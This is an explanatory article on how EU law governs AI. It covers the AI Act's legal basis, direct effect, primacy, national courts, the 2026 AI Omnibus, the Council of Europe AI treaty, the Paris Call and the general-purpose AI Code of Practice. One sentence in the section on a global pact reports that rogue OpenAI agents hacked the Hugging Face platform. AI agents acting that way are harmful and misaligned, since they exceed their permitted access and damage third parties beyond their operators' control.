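# Binding law or negotiated rules for AI in the European Union, and how enforcement works in national courts

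## How EU law binds, and which courts apply it

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states that make some of their laws together. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on artificial intelligence that applies to companies and public bodies in all of those states. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. But the Act also relies partly on negotiated rules, because companies help write the codes of practice and technical standards that fill in part of its detail. How a binding rule compares with a negotiated one also depends on who can enforce it, and in the EU, authorities and judges in the member states do much of the enforcement.

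### The AI Act in outline

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It sorts these systems by risk. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet strict requirements. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in an annex; National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices or toys. Transparency duties require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and deepfakes to carry a label. Most other systems face few duties.

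General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, have their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyber offence or loss of control.

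The Act binds providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or model and put it on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also binds deployers in the EU, meaning those who use a system professionally. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that the Act also covers firms outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. The Act does not cover purely military, defence and national security uses.

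The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has already postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. The dates below come from EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and, for general-purpose models, from the consolidated articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
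|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

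A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect for it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Regulations, directives, decisions and recommendations

Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) lists the forms EU law can take. A regulation has general application, binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. The AI Act and the AI Omnibus are both regulations.

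A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve but leaves the form and methods to national authorities, so each state has to write the rule into its own law. Directive 2011/93/EU, on the sexual abuse of children, matters for AI because the new ban on systems that generate child abuse material uses its definitions. The ban also makes an exception where national law recognises a defence, for example for police work. Although the ban is in a regulation, it may therefore cover slightly different conduct in different countries.

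A decision binds its addressees, often a single company. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems, issues a decision when it finds that a company has broken the AI Act. Article 75b in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets it accept promises that a company offers during an investigation and make them legally binding on that company by decision.

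Recommendations and opinions have no binding force. Much of the guidance on AI has the same status, including the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes as non-binding in *Prohibited practices*. Such texts can still gain legal effect when binding law refers to them. The AI Omnibus, for example, defines small and medium-sized enterprises by reference to a 2003 Commission recommendation, so that definition now helps to decide which companies may file simplified technical documentation.

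### Direct applicability, direct effect and primacy

An EU regulation is directly applicable, which means that it is law in every member state without national legislation. For example, the duty to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot began to bind companies in Portugal and Finland on 2 August 2026, and neither country's parliament had to vote on it.

Member states must set penalties under the AI Act and choose the authorities that enforce it, and many were slow. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. By then the Act's prohibitions had bound companies for more than a year.

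Direct effect is a separate quality, which a rule has if a person can rely on it before a national judge. The doctrine comes from *Van Gend en Loos*, a customs dispute decided by the European Court of Justice (1963). In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany. Dutch customs charged 8 per cent duty instead of the earlier 3 because the Netherlands had moved the product to a different tariff class. The company objected that a standstill clause in the treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, forbade member states to raise duties on each other's goods. A Dutch court asked the Court of Justice whether a private company could invoke that clause. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) recounts that three of the six member states and the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, thought it could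 not, but the Court held that it could.

The test comes from the Court's reasoning. The clause was a clear and unconditional prohibition that did not depend on further legislation by a state, so a judge could apply it as it stood.

Article 86 of the AI Act looks like a good candidate for direct effect because it identifies who holds the right, who owes the duty and what the duty is. Once the rules for listed high-risk uses apply, a person refused a bank loan on the basis of such a system could ask a court to order an explanation. Article 99 would be a poor candidate, at least as a source of individual rights. It requires member states to lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, and a judge cannot determine the fine for a given breach from those words. Both articles are directly applicable, so a rule can be law throughout the EU and still give individuals little to rely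 on in court.

In *Marshall* (1986), the Court of Justice held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private person. If a state fails to put a directive into national law, a claimant can invoke its clear and unconditional rules against the state but not against a company. Regulations can impose obligations on companies directly, which matters for AI because the defendant will often be a company.

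Under the principle of primacy, an EU rule prevails over a national law that conflicts with it. The Court established this in 1964 in *Costa v ENEL*, after Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay an electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the Italian power industry and argued that the nationalisation law breached the treaty. If a member state passed a statute that let city councils score residents in a way Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, its judges would have to refuse to apply the statute. Primacy applies only where the rules conflict. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, so a stricter national rule of that kind stands.

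*Revolutionizing European law*, a history of the *Van Gend en Loos* judgment, describes the resulting system as highly fragile because it depended on national courts cooperating through the preliminary reference, a question on EU law that a national court sends to the Court of Justice before deciding its case. The judgment's full effects came only after the Single European Act of 1986, more than twenty years later. This is some reason for caution about the AI Act, whose new individual rights will have little effect until people bring claims and judges are willing to apply them.

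### The institutions and the two EU courts

The European Commission proposes EU legislation and enforces part of it. For AI it does both, since the AI Office is one of its services; legally, a reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the national governments sit, then have to agree on the text. The AI Omnibus took this route, from a Commission proposal in November 2025 to signature in July 2026. (The Council of Europe, despite its name, is a separate international organisation with its own AI treaty.)

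The treaties use "Court of Justice of the European Union" as the joint name for two courts in Luxembourg, the General Court and the Court of Justice. A company that wants an EU decision annulled normally goes to the General Court first. Under the AI Omnibus, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decisions, so a provider that contests an AI Office fine goes to the General Court rather than a national court. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court on points of law. It also rules on cases that the Commission brings against member states for breaking EU law, answers national courts' questions about the AI Act, and gives opinions on whether a planned international agreement is compatible with the treaties.

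Only a national court can hear a citizen's claim against an AI company, such as a job applicant's suit against the maker of a hiring system.

### Why national courts are the "ordinary" courts of EU law

The fullest account of why this task belongs to national courts is in Opinion 1/09, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion on unified patent litigation system* (2011). In 2009 the Council had asked whether the treaties allowed a planned European and Community Patents Court. An international agreement between the EU, its member states and several non-EU countries would have created this court and given it exclusive power over most patent lawsuits, including claims for infringement, damages and revocation. The Court of Justice found the agreement incompatible with the treaties.

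The judges began from the idea that the Court of Justice and the courts of the member states together guard the EU legal order. The patents court would have applied EU regulations, directives and fundamental rights while standing outside the EU's judicial system. It would have replaced national courts in its field, and they would have lost their power to refer questions in that field to the Court of Justice. When a national court breaches EU law, the Commission can take the member state to the Court of Justice, and under certain conditions the injured person can claim damages from the state. Neither would have been possible if the patents court had breached EU law. The judges concluded that member states cannot take away their own courts' task of applying EU law as its "ordinary" courts. Baratta (2011), in *National Courts as 'Guardians' and 'Ordinary Courts' of EU Law*, counted the opinion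 among the Court's most conspicuous constitutional contributions.

The Court did not rule out all shared or international courts. It contrasted the plan with the Benelux Court, which several member states share and which is part of the EU system. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, follows that pattern and includes only EU member states. In earlier opinions, the Court had also accepted tribunals that interpret only the agreement that created them.

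States could probably set up a tribunal to interpret a global AI treaty's own provisions. But if the reasoning on patents carries over to AI, as seems likely, they could not give a tribunal outside the EU's judicial system exclusive power over private lawsuits under the AI Act.

In Germany, Italy and many other member states, lawyers use "ordinary courts" only for the civil and criminal courts, not for the administrative courts, which review what public authorities do. The Court of Justice uses the term for all of them. For example, if a German authority orders a provider to take its AI system off the market, the provider can challenge the order before an administrative court. German lawyers would not call that an ordinary court, but it is one in the sense of Opinion 1/09, because it has to apply the AI Act and can refer questions to the Court of Justice. "National courts" is the safer name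 for the whole group, and "civil courts" for those that hear private claims for damages or injunctions.

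## The EU's legal power to pass AI legislation

The EU can legislate on AI, although its treaties do not mention the subject. It has only the powers that the member states gave it in the treaties, and every EU law must name the treaty article it is based on. The Court of Justice can annul a law that its named article does not cover. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on EU digital finance law, points out that the treaties contain no dedicated power over digital matters and that the EU now uses Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) almost automatically instead. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Most of the AI Act is based on Article 114, but a few rules on police use of AI are based on Article 16, which lets the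 EU legislate on personal data.

### What Article 114 requires

A law under Article 114 must bring national rules closer together, and its object must be the establishment and functioning of the internal market. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) takes these two conditions from the case law.

The best-known law to fail was a 1998 directive that banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. The treaty ruled out EU harmonisation of public-health law, so the legislators relied on the predecessor of Article 114. Germany challenged the directive and won in the Court of Justice's *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually known as *Tobacco Advertising*. The judges held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market. Differences between national laws that might in theory hinder trade are not enough to justify a law, because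 judges would then have almost nothing to review. A law may prevent future obstacles to trade, but those obstacles must be likely, and preventing them must be the law's purpose. A law meant to remove distortions of competition must address appreciable ones.

The Court then considered each kind of advertising the directive banned. It would have accepted a ban in newspapers and magazines, because national restrictions were growing and would probably obstruct sales of the foreign press, though they had not yet done so. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema screens did nothing to help trade in those things. The Court could have accepted some sponsorship bans, because sports events were moving to countries that allowed tobacco sponsors. The directive also failed to guarantee free movement for products that complied with it, and member states could still impose stricter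 rules. The Court annulled the whole directive, since keeping only the lawful parts would have meant rewriting the text. Germany also challenged the narrower directive that followed, and in December 2006 the Court dismissed all five of its arguments, according to an abstract at European Sources Online.

Germany had also argued that the first directive's "centre of gravity" was public health, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground. It held that once a law meets the conditions of Article 114, health protection may be a decisive factor in the legislators' choices. This part of the judgment is the most relevant to AI, where the same question arises about fundamental rights.

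### The test applied to the AI Act

Recital 3, in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), states that certain member states had already explored national rules on AI and that differing rules could fragment the market. This is thin evidence of diverging national laws, since the recital names no state or law. But Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* cites a 2015 judgment on trade in seal products, *Inuit*, under which a preamble need only describe the general situation, without identifying the states concerned. Differing national rules were also more likely to hurt trade in AI than in parasols. A company can offer the same hiring software in 27 countries at once, so if France required a licence for it and Spain did not, the difference would hinder sales directly.

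The AI Act's guarantee of free movement, which the tobacco directive lacked, is evidence of a genuine market aim. Under recital 1, AI-based goods and services move freely across borders, and member states may not restrict them unless the Act explicitly allows it.

The Act looks more open to legal challenge where it governs conduct that has little to do with trade. Even a municipal welfare office that uses a high-risk system only on local residents will owe them an explanation under Article 86. A challenger could compare that duty to the ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays. That argument would probably fail, because the Court held in *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), a dispute about publishing the salaries of Austrian public employees, that a harmonising law need not have a cross-border link in every situation it covers.

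The ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, which the AI Omnibus added in 2026, is a harder case. In recital 11 of the text from the Council of the European Union, the legislators justified the ban by the need to protect women, children and others, and to clarify the obligations of providers and deployers. They did not mention diverging national bans there, though they plausibly could have, since governments were under pressure to act against "nudifier" apps. The Court would probably accept the ban as part of a harmonised list.

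Two further principles limit how the EU uses its powers. Subsidiarity means that the EU should act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better. Proportionality means that the law must not go further than necessary. Recital 176 of the AI Act covers both briefly, citing the "scale or effects" of the action. The Court reviews such assessments lightly. National parliaments also receive each draft and have eight weeks to object on subsidiarity grounds, which can oblige the Commission to review its proposal.

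In its November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus, the European Commission addressed subsidiarity even more briefly, arguing that only the EU can amend the Act because it exists at EU level. The Commission skipped an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description understates the changes, since the law postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, but the understatement does not make the law invalid.

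### Article 16 and police use of biometrics

Recital 3 ties Article 16 to three uses of AI in law enforcement: remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition; risk assessments of individuals; and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical traits. The rules on these uses restrict what the police may do with personal data, so the power to regulate the market did not seem enough on its own.

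Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* summarises a 2022 opinion in which the Council's lawyers rejected Article 87, the EU's power over police cooperation, as a legal basis for the draft. They thought the draft followed the logic of product safety and affected the police only incidentally. They accepted Article 16 alongside Article 114 because data protection was inseparable from the market aim and not subordinate to it.

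Basing the Act's police rules on Article 16 affects where they apply, because Denmark and Ireland have special positions on EU police and justice law. Under recitals 40 and 41, these rules do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where it takes part in the relevant forms of cooperation. The Act is therefore not fully uniform across the 27 member states on policing, one of its most disputed subjects.

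### Giving enforcement powers to an EU body

Article 114 covers harmonisation, meaning measures that bring national laws closer together. It does not obviously cover an EU body that gives orders to individual companies, as the AI Office can. The Court considered a similar power in a case about short selling, which means selling shares one does not own to profit from a fall in their price. After the financial crisis, the EU passed a regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to annul that power. Advocate General Jääskinen agreed that it went beyond harmonisation (Court of Justice, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013), but the Court dismissed the British action entirely (Court of Justice, *Judgment in Case C-270/12*, 2014).

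The judges reasoned that legislators may choose the method of harmonisation, especially in technically complex fields. Where common general rules are not enough to keep a market uniform, the law may also provide for measures on specific products or decisions addressed to particular companies. The judges also relied on the limits on ESMA's power. ESMA could act only against a threat with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. These limits met the requirements of the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, under which the EU may not give an outside body broad, ill-defined discretion. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019), a comment that welcomed the outcome, found that the Court had made the *Meroni* rule more flexible.

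The AI Office is part of the Commission, which the treaties themselves empower to take decisions, so the *Meroni* problem hardly arises. The Court's holding in the ESMA case that a market law can include decisions against individual companies also applies to AI. But ESMA's power was a last resort, whereas the AI Office is the first and often the only supervisor of general-purpose models and, since the AI Omnibus, of some systems built on them. A company contesting a fine could argue that this goes too far, but it would have to explain why the Court should treat the Commission more strictly than an agency.

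### The objection that a market power is protecting rights

Marusvić describes Article 114 as a power defined by its function. It covers almost any subject that legislators can connect with the market, and the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill has called the result "competence creep". Critics see an example in the AI Act, which extends to privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and human dignity. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights cannot serve as the legal basis instead, because under its Article 51 it gives the EU no new powers. The critics argue that if the Act's real purpose is to protect rights and the market is only a pretext, the legislators took a power that the member states never gave them.

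Whether this succeeds depends on whether the Court weighs a law's purposes against each other or looks at the law's effect on trade. *Tobacco Advertising* suggests the second approach. Under it, a law can be driven mainly by concern for rights as long as its uniform rules also remove likely obstacles to trade, as they do for software. Marusvić herself concludes that the Act genuinely serves the market, because it prevents fragmentation and builds a regulated market for AI. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competing European values under the spotlight of the AI Act* (2024) adds that the EU regularly uses Article 114 for subjects that mainly concern democracy, such as media freedom. This practice does not prove that the Act is legal, but it makes a sudden change of course by the Court unlikely.

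Another criticism would remain even if a court upheld the Act. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen, commenting on the draft, warned that the market framing could obscure the aim of protecting rights and confuse readers who are not experts. Marusvić reports the related worry that conformity assessments, the checks a high-risk system must pass before sale, turn questions of rights into technical procedure. Providers carry out many of these checks themselves. Whether a hiring tool discriminates against women then becomes partly a question about test data and documentation, and a provider may meet the requirements on paper while the tool still disadvantages women.

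### What the Act leaves out

The limits of EU competence explain some of the Act's exclusions. Under *Article 2*, in the amended text reproduced by the compliance company Holistic AI, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems used purely for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. But if a company sells a drone-vision system to both an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police use. *Recital 24*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the legislators' justification, which includes Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. That clause leaves national security to each member state.

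Some scholars think that the national security exclusion is wider than the treaties require. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the Court applied EU law to a British rule that made telecoms companies pass data to the security services. The commentary also notes that legislators settled the exclusion in the last stage of negotiations and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A police unit that uses AI to monitor extremists could describe its work as either.

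The Act deliberately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as development work before a product reaches the market, although it does cover tests in real-world conditions. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system. A firm that uses an unreleased AI system in its EU offices to write ordinary software may therefore already fall under the Act, while a firm that uses it only for research may not. The Commission has promised guidance on this distinction, with priority for drug and medical device development. Private, non-professional users have no duties as deployers, and free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

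The AI Act only partly covers some regulated products, such as cars and aircraft. Most requirements for AI in these products come through product-specific laws. The AI Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

### How far the Act blocks stricter national laws

Within the Act's scope, member states can neither weaken its requirements nor add stricter ones. A member state that required a national safety licence for general-purpose models would almost certainly be in breach. Under recital 9, however, the Act does not affect national laws that are not specific to AI and pursue other legitimate aims, such as general labour laws or laws protecting minors. On that basis, a member state could probably apply a minimum age for all online services to chatbots, but it is less certain that it could set one for chatbots alone.

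The Act also lets member states adopt stricter national rules on AI in some areas, including the protection of workers, as already described, and remote biometric identification. Article 5 lets a state go further than the EU on the latter, so a national parliament could ban its police from using live facial recognition. Separately, Article 114 TFEU lets a state ask the Commission to approve a stricter new rule. The state must have new scientific evidence on the protection of the environment or the workplace and a problem specific to that state, so few AI laws would qualify.

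### Whether anyone is challenging the Act

No challenge to the validity of the AI Act appears to be pending. Governments have about two months from a law's publication to ask the Court to annul it. With the Court's standard extensions, that period ended in October 2024 for the Act and in October 2026 for the AI Omnibus. A case filed against the Omnibus shortly before the deadline may not be public yet, because notices of new cases appear with some delay.

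The Act's validity can also come up indirectly, when a national court refers the question or when a company contests an AI Office decision. Tobacco manufacturers contested the 1998 directive in the United Kingdom, and the High Court referred the question to the Court of Justice (*Judgments of the Court in Cases C-376/98 and C-74/99*, 2000). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two references, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first he knew of to invoke the AI Act's substantive rules. Both concern the right to an explanation in Article 86, not the EU's power to pass the Act. The first serious challenge to that power may come only after a large fine.

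### How the EU makes and amends such a law

Both the AI Act and the AI Omnibus went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council can each amend the Commission's proposal but must adopt the same text. In the Council, 15 of the 27 governments can pass a law if they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then vote on the result.

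The AI Act took more than three years to pass. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, the date on EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position in December 2022, Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023. Formal votes followed in March and May 2024, and the Act was published on 12 July 2024.

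The AI Omnibus took eight months. The negotiators had a deadline of 2 August 2026, when most high-risk rules were due to apply. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement reposted by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the legislators gave the postponement the utmost priority because of this deadline. The amending law entered into force six days before it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
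| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposal |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament's negotiating position |
| 7 May 2026 | Political agreement between Parliament and Council |
| 13 May 2026 | Member states' ambassadors approve the agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the text |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts the text |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

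PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament's opening position passed in March by 569 votes to 45. By June the majority for the negotiated text had fallen to 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council's representative had already promised by letter on 13 May that the Council would approve Parliament's position if it matched the agreement, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The Council could then adopt the law without reopening it. Any formation of ministers can pass an agreed text, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that this one was adopted at a meeting of employment and health ministers.

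The negotiators changed the proposal a good deal. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a comparison of the successive versions by the law firm Cuatrecasas, shows what each institution wanted. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start some months after it confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and set fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to drop companies' duty to promote AI literacy among their staff, but Parliament kept it in a weaker form. In March, the Council and Parliament each added a version of the ban on nudifier systems, which the Commission had not proposed.

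### Delegated and implementing acts

Some changes to the rules do not need this procedure. Under Article 290 TFEU, a law can empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The AI Act gives such powers for five years at a time, and either Parliament or the Council can withdraw the power, or block a delegated act within three months. The Commission can use delegated acts to add a use to the high-risk list within the areas already named there, or to change the amount of training computation above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Adding a prohibited practice requires a new law.

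The AI Omnibus added to the Commission's workload. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people well enough to relax particular duties under the AI Act. By 2 August 2028 it must write the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law. The adopted text provides for duties to be relaxed through delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, although the Council's announcement called them implementing acts.

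Implementing acts, under Article 291 TFEU, set uniform conditions for carrying out a law without changing it. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft and can stop it. Parliament can object that the Commission is exceeding its powers, but it cannot block the act. The AI Act uses implementing acts for the procedures for fining providers of general-purpose models and for the common rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists both among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

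## Treaties, codes and standards as alternatives to legislation

The EU tried voluntary rules for AI before it legislated. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union’s AI Act*, recount that in 2018 the Commission resisted calls for new laws and instead convened a group of 52 experts, about half of them from industry. In April 2019 the group published non-binding ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. Two months later the same experts recommended new legal safeguards, and within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become Commission president, promised legislation.

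Negotiated rules have continued since the AI Act passed, outside it in treaties and declarations, and inside it in codes and standards. These texts differ widely in whom they bind and how a judge can use them.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened it for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. The parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, to assess risks and to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed.

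The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The Council of Europe's conditions require five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before April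 2027.

None of the 27 EU countries appears on the list of signatories, because the EU joined in their place. Under Article 216(2) TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states, so Portugal will have to comply with a treaty it never signed. The three European ratifications must come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

The treaty covers public authorities and private bodies acting for them, but each party may choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU declared that it would do the same by implementing the AI Act, so a company that complies with the Act will have few, if any, new duties.

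#### When a treaty has direct effect

Once the treaty is in force, it will be part of EU law, but that alone will not let anyone rely on it in court. The Court of Justice set out the test for EU agreements in *Demirel* (1987). Meryem Demirel had joined her husband, a Turkish worker, in Germany on a visitor's visa, and the city of Schwäbisch Gmünd ordered her to leave. She invoked the association agreement with Turkey, which provided for free movement of workers in stages. The Court held that a provision of such an agreement has direct effect if its wording, and the agreement's purpose and nature, show that it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on further measures. The provisions on free movement depended on further measures, so she could not rely on them.

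An agreement's purpose and nature can rule out direct effect even where a clause looks precise. For example, the Court normally refuses to review EU laws against World Trade Organization agreements, partly because those agreements leave governments room to negotiate over a breach.

The Framework Convention would probably fail the *Demirel* test. Most of its articles require each party to adopt or maintain measures towards a goal but let it choose which ones. A rejected job applicant could not sue an employer for breaching these articles.

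A treaty without direct effect can still influence a judgment. In a 2011 case, a Slovak environmental association relied on the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that the EU had joined, when it sought to take part in proceedings on exceptions to the protection of brown bears. The Court of Justice found that the relevant clause had no direct effect, but it told the Slovak court to interpret its procedural rules, as far as possible, so that the association could bring its challenge. The Framework Convention requires parties to give affected people enough information to contest a decision. A judge could use that requirement to interpret Article 86 of the AI Act in favour of a person seeking a more detailed explanation.

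No international court will enforce the treaty. Parties must report on their implementation within two years and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The EU has a stronger means of enforcement, because the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaching an agreement that the EU has concluded.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, heads of state and government and AI company executives signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It follows several earlier voluntary undertakings, including the Frontier Safety Commitments from the AI summit in Seoul (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

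Published lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six governments, ten companies and four non-profit organisations. The Canadian office added that the call remained open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference. Finland, France and the Netherlands are the only EU member states on either list, and the EU is on neither.

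The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

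The Paris Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and no institution is responsible for checking compliance. The Dutch government classifies it as a diplomatic statement, and a national judge could not order a signatory to carry it out. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call has no means of enforcement. The objection is fair in legal terms, but seven of the nine companies on the Dutch list had already signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which covers much of the same ground and which the Commission monitors. The call may therefore change more in signatory countries outside the EU.

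### The push for a global pact

Later in November the EU renewed its efforts to reach a global AI pact. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that Brussels had failed to win over President Trump but was encouraged by his party's losses in the midterm elections, which were partly due to concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argued that incidents such as the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents often crossed borders and were likely to recur.

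No draft is public, so nobody can yet say whom a pact would bind. The European organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a narrower proposal in an open letter, asking EU leaders to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

If the pact became a treaty, the Commission would normally negotiate it under a mandate from the Council. Parliament would have to consent before the Council could conclude it. Individual member states probably could not sign a separate treaty on the same subjects, because under Article 3(2) TFEU only the EU can conclude agreements that may affect its common rules.

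An international agreement concluded by the EU ranks above EU regulations. An agreement that set only minimum requirements would leave the AI Act's stricter rules intact, but one that obliged the parties to accept each other's safety tests could override parts of the Act. Governments with lighter rules might demand such acceptance in return for signing.

### The 2023 proposal for codes of conduct

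In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Under their proposal for "mandatory self-regulation", developers would follow codes of conduct and draw up model cards, documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. A public body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, though governments could introduce them later if developers broke the codes.

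The phrase is close to a contradiction, since a duty without a sanction depends on the developer's goodwill. A national court would have had little to apply except perhaps the duty to produce a model card. The three governments were reasonably concerned, however, that untested legal requirements could soon be out of date.

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The duties of model providers became binding, with fines for breaches, and a code of practice would describe how to meet those duties. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, then the best-known model developers in France and Germany, later signed the code.

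### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code in a process that the AI Office organised. They chaired working groups and revised the text after comments from model providers, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups. The European Parliamentary Research Service counts 40 measures in the fourth and final version. That version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and, as Andrews notes, only three weeks before the legal duties took effect.

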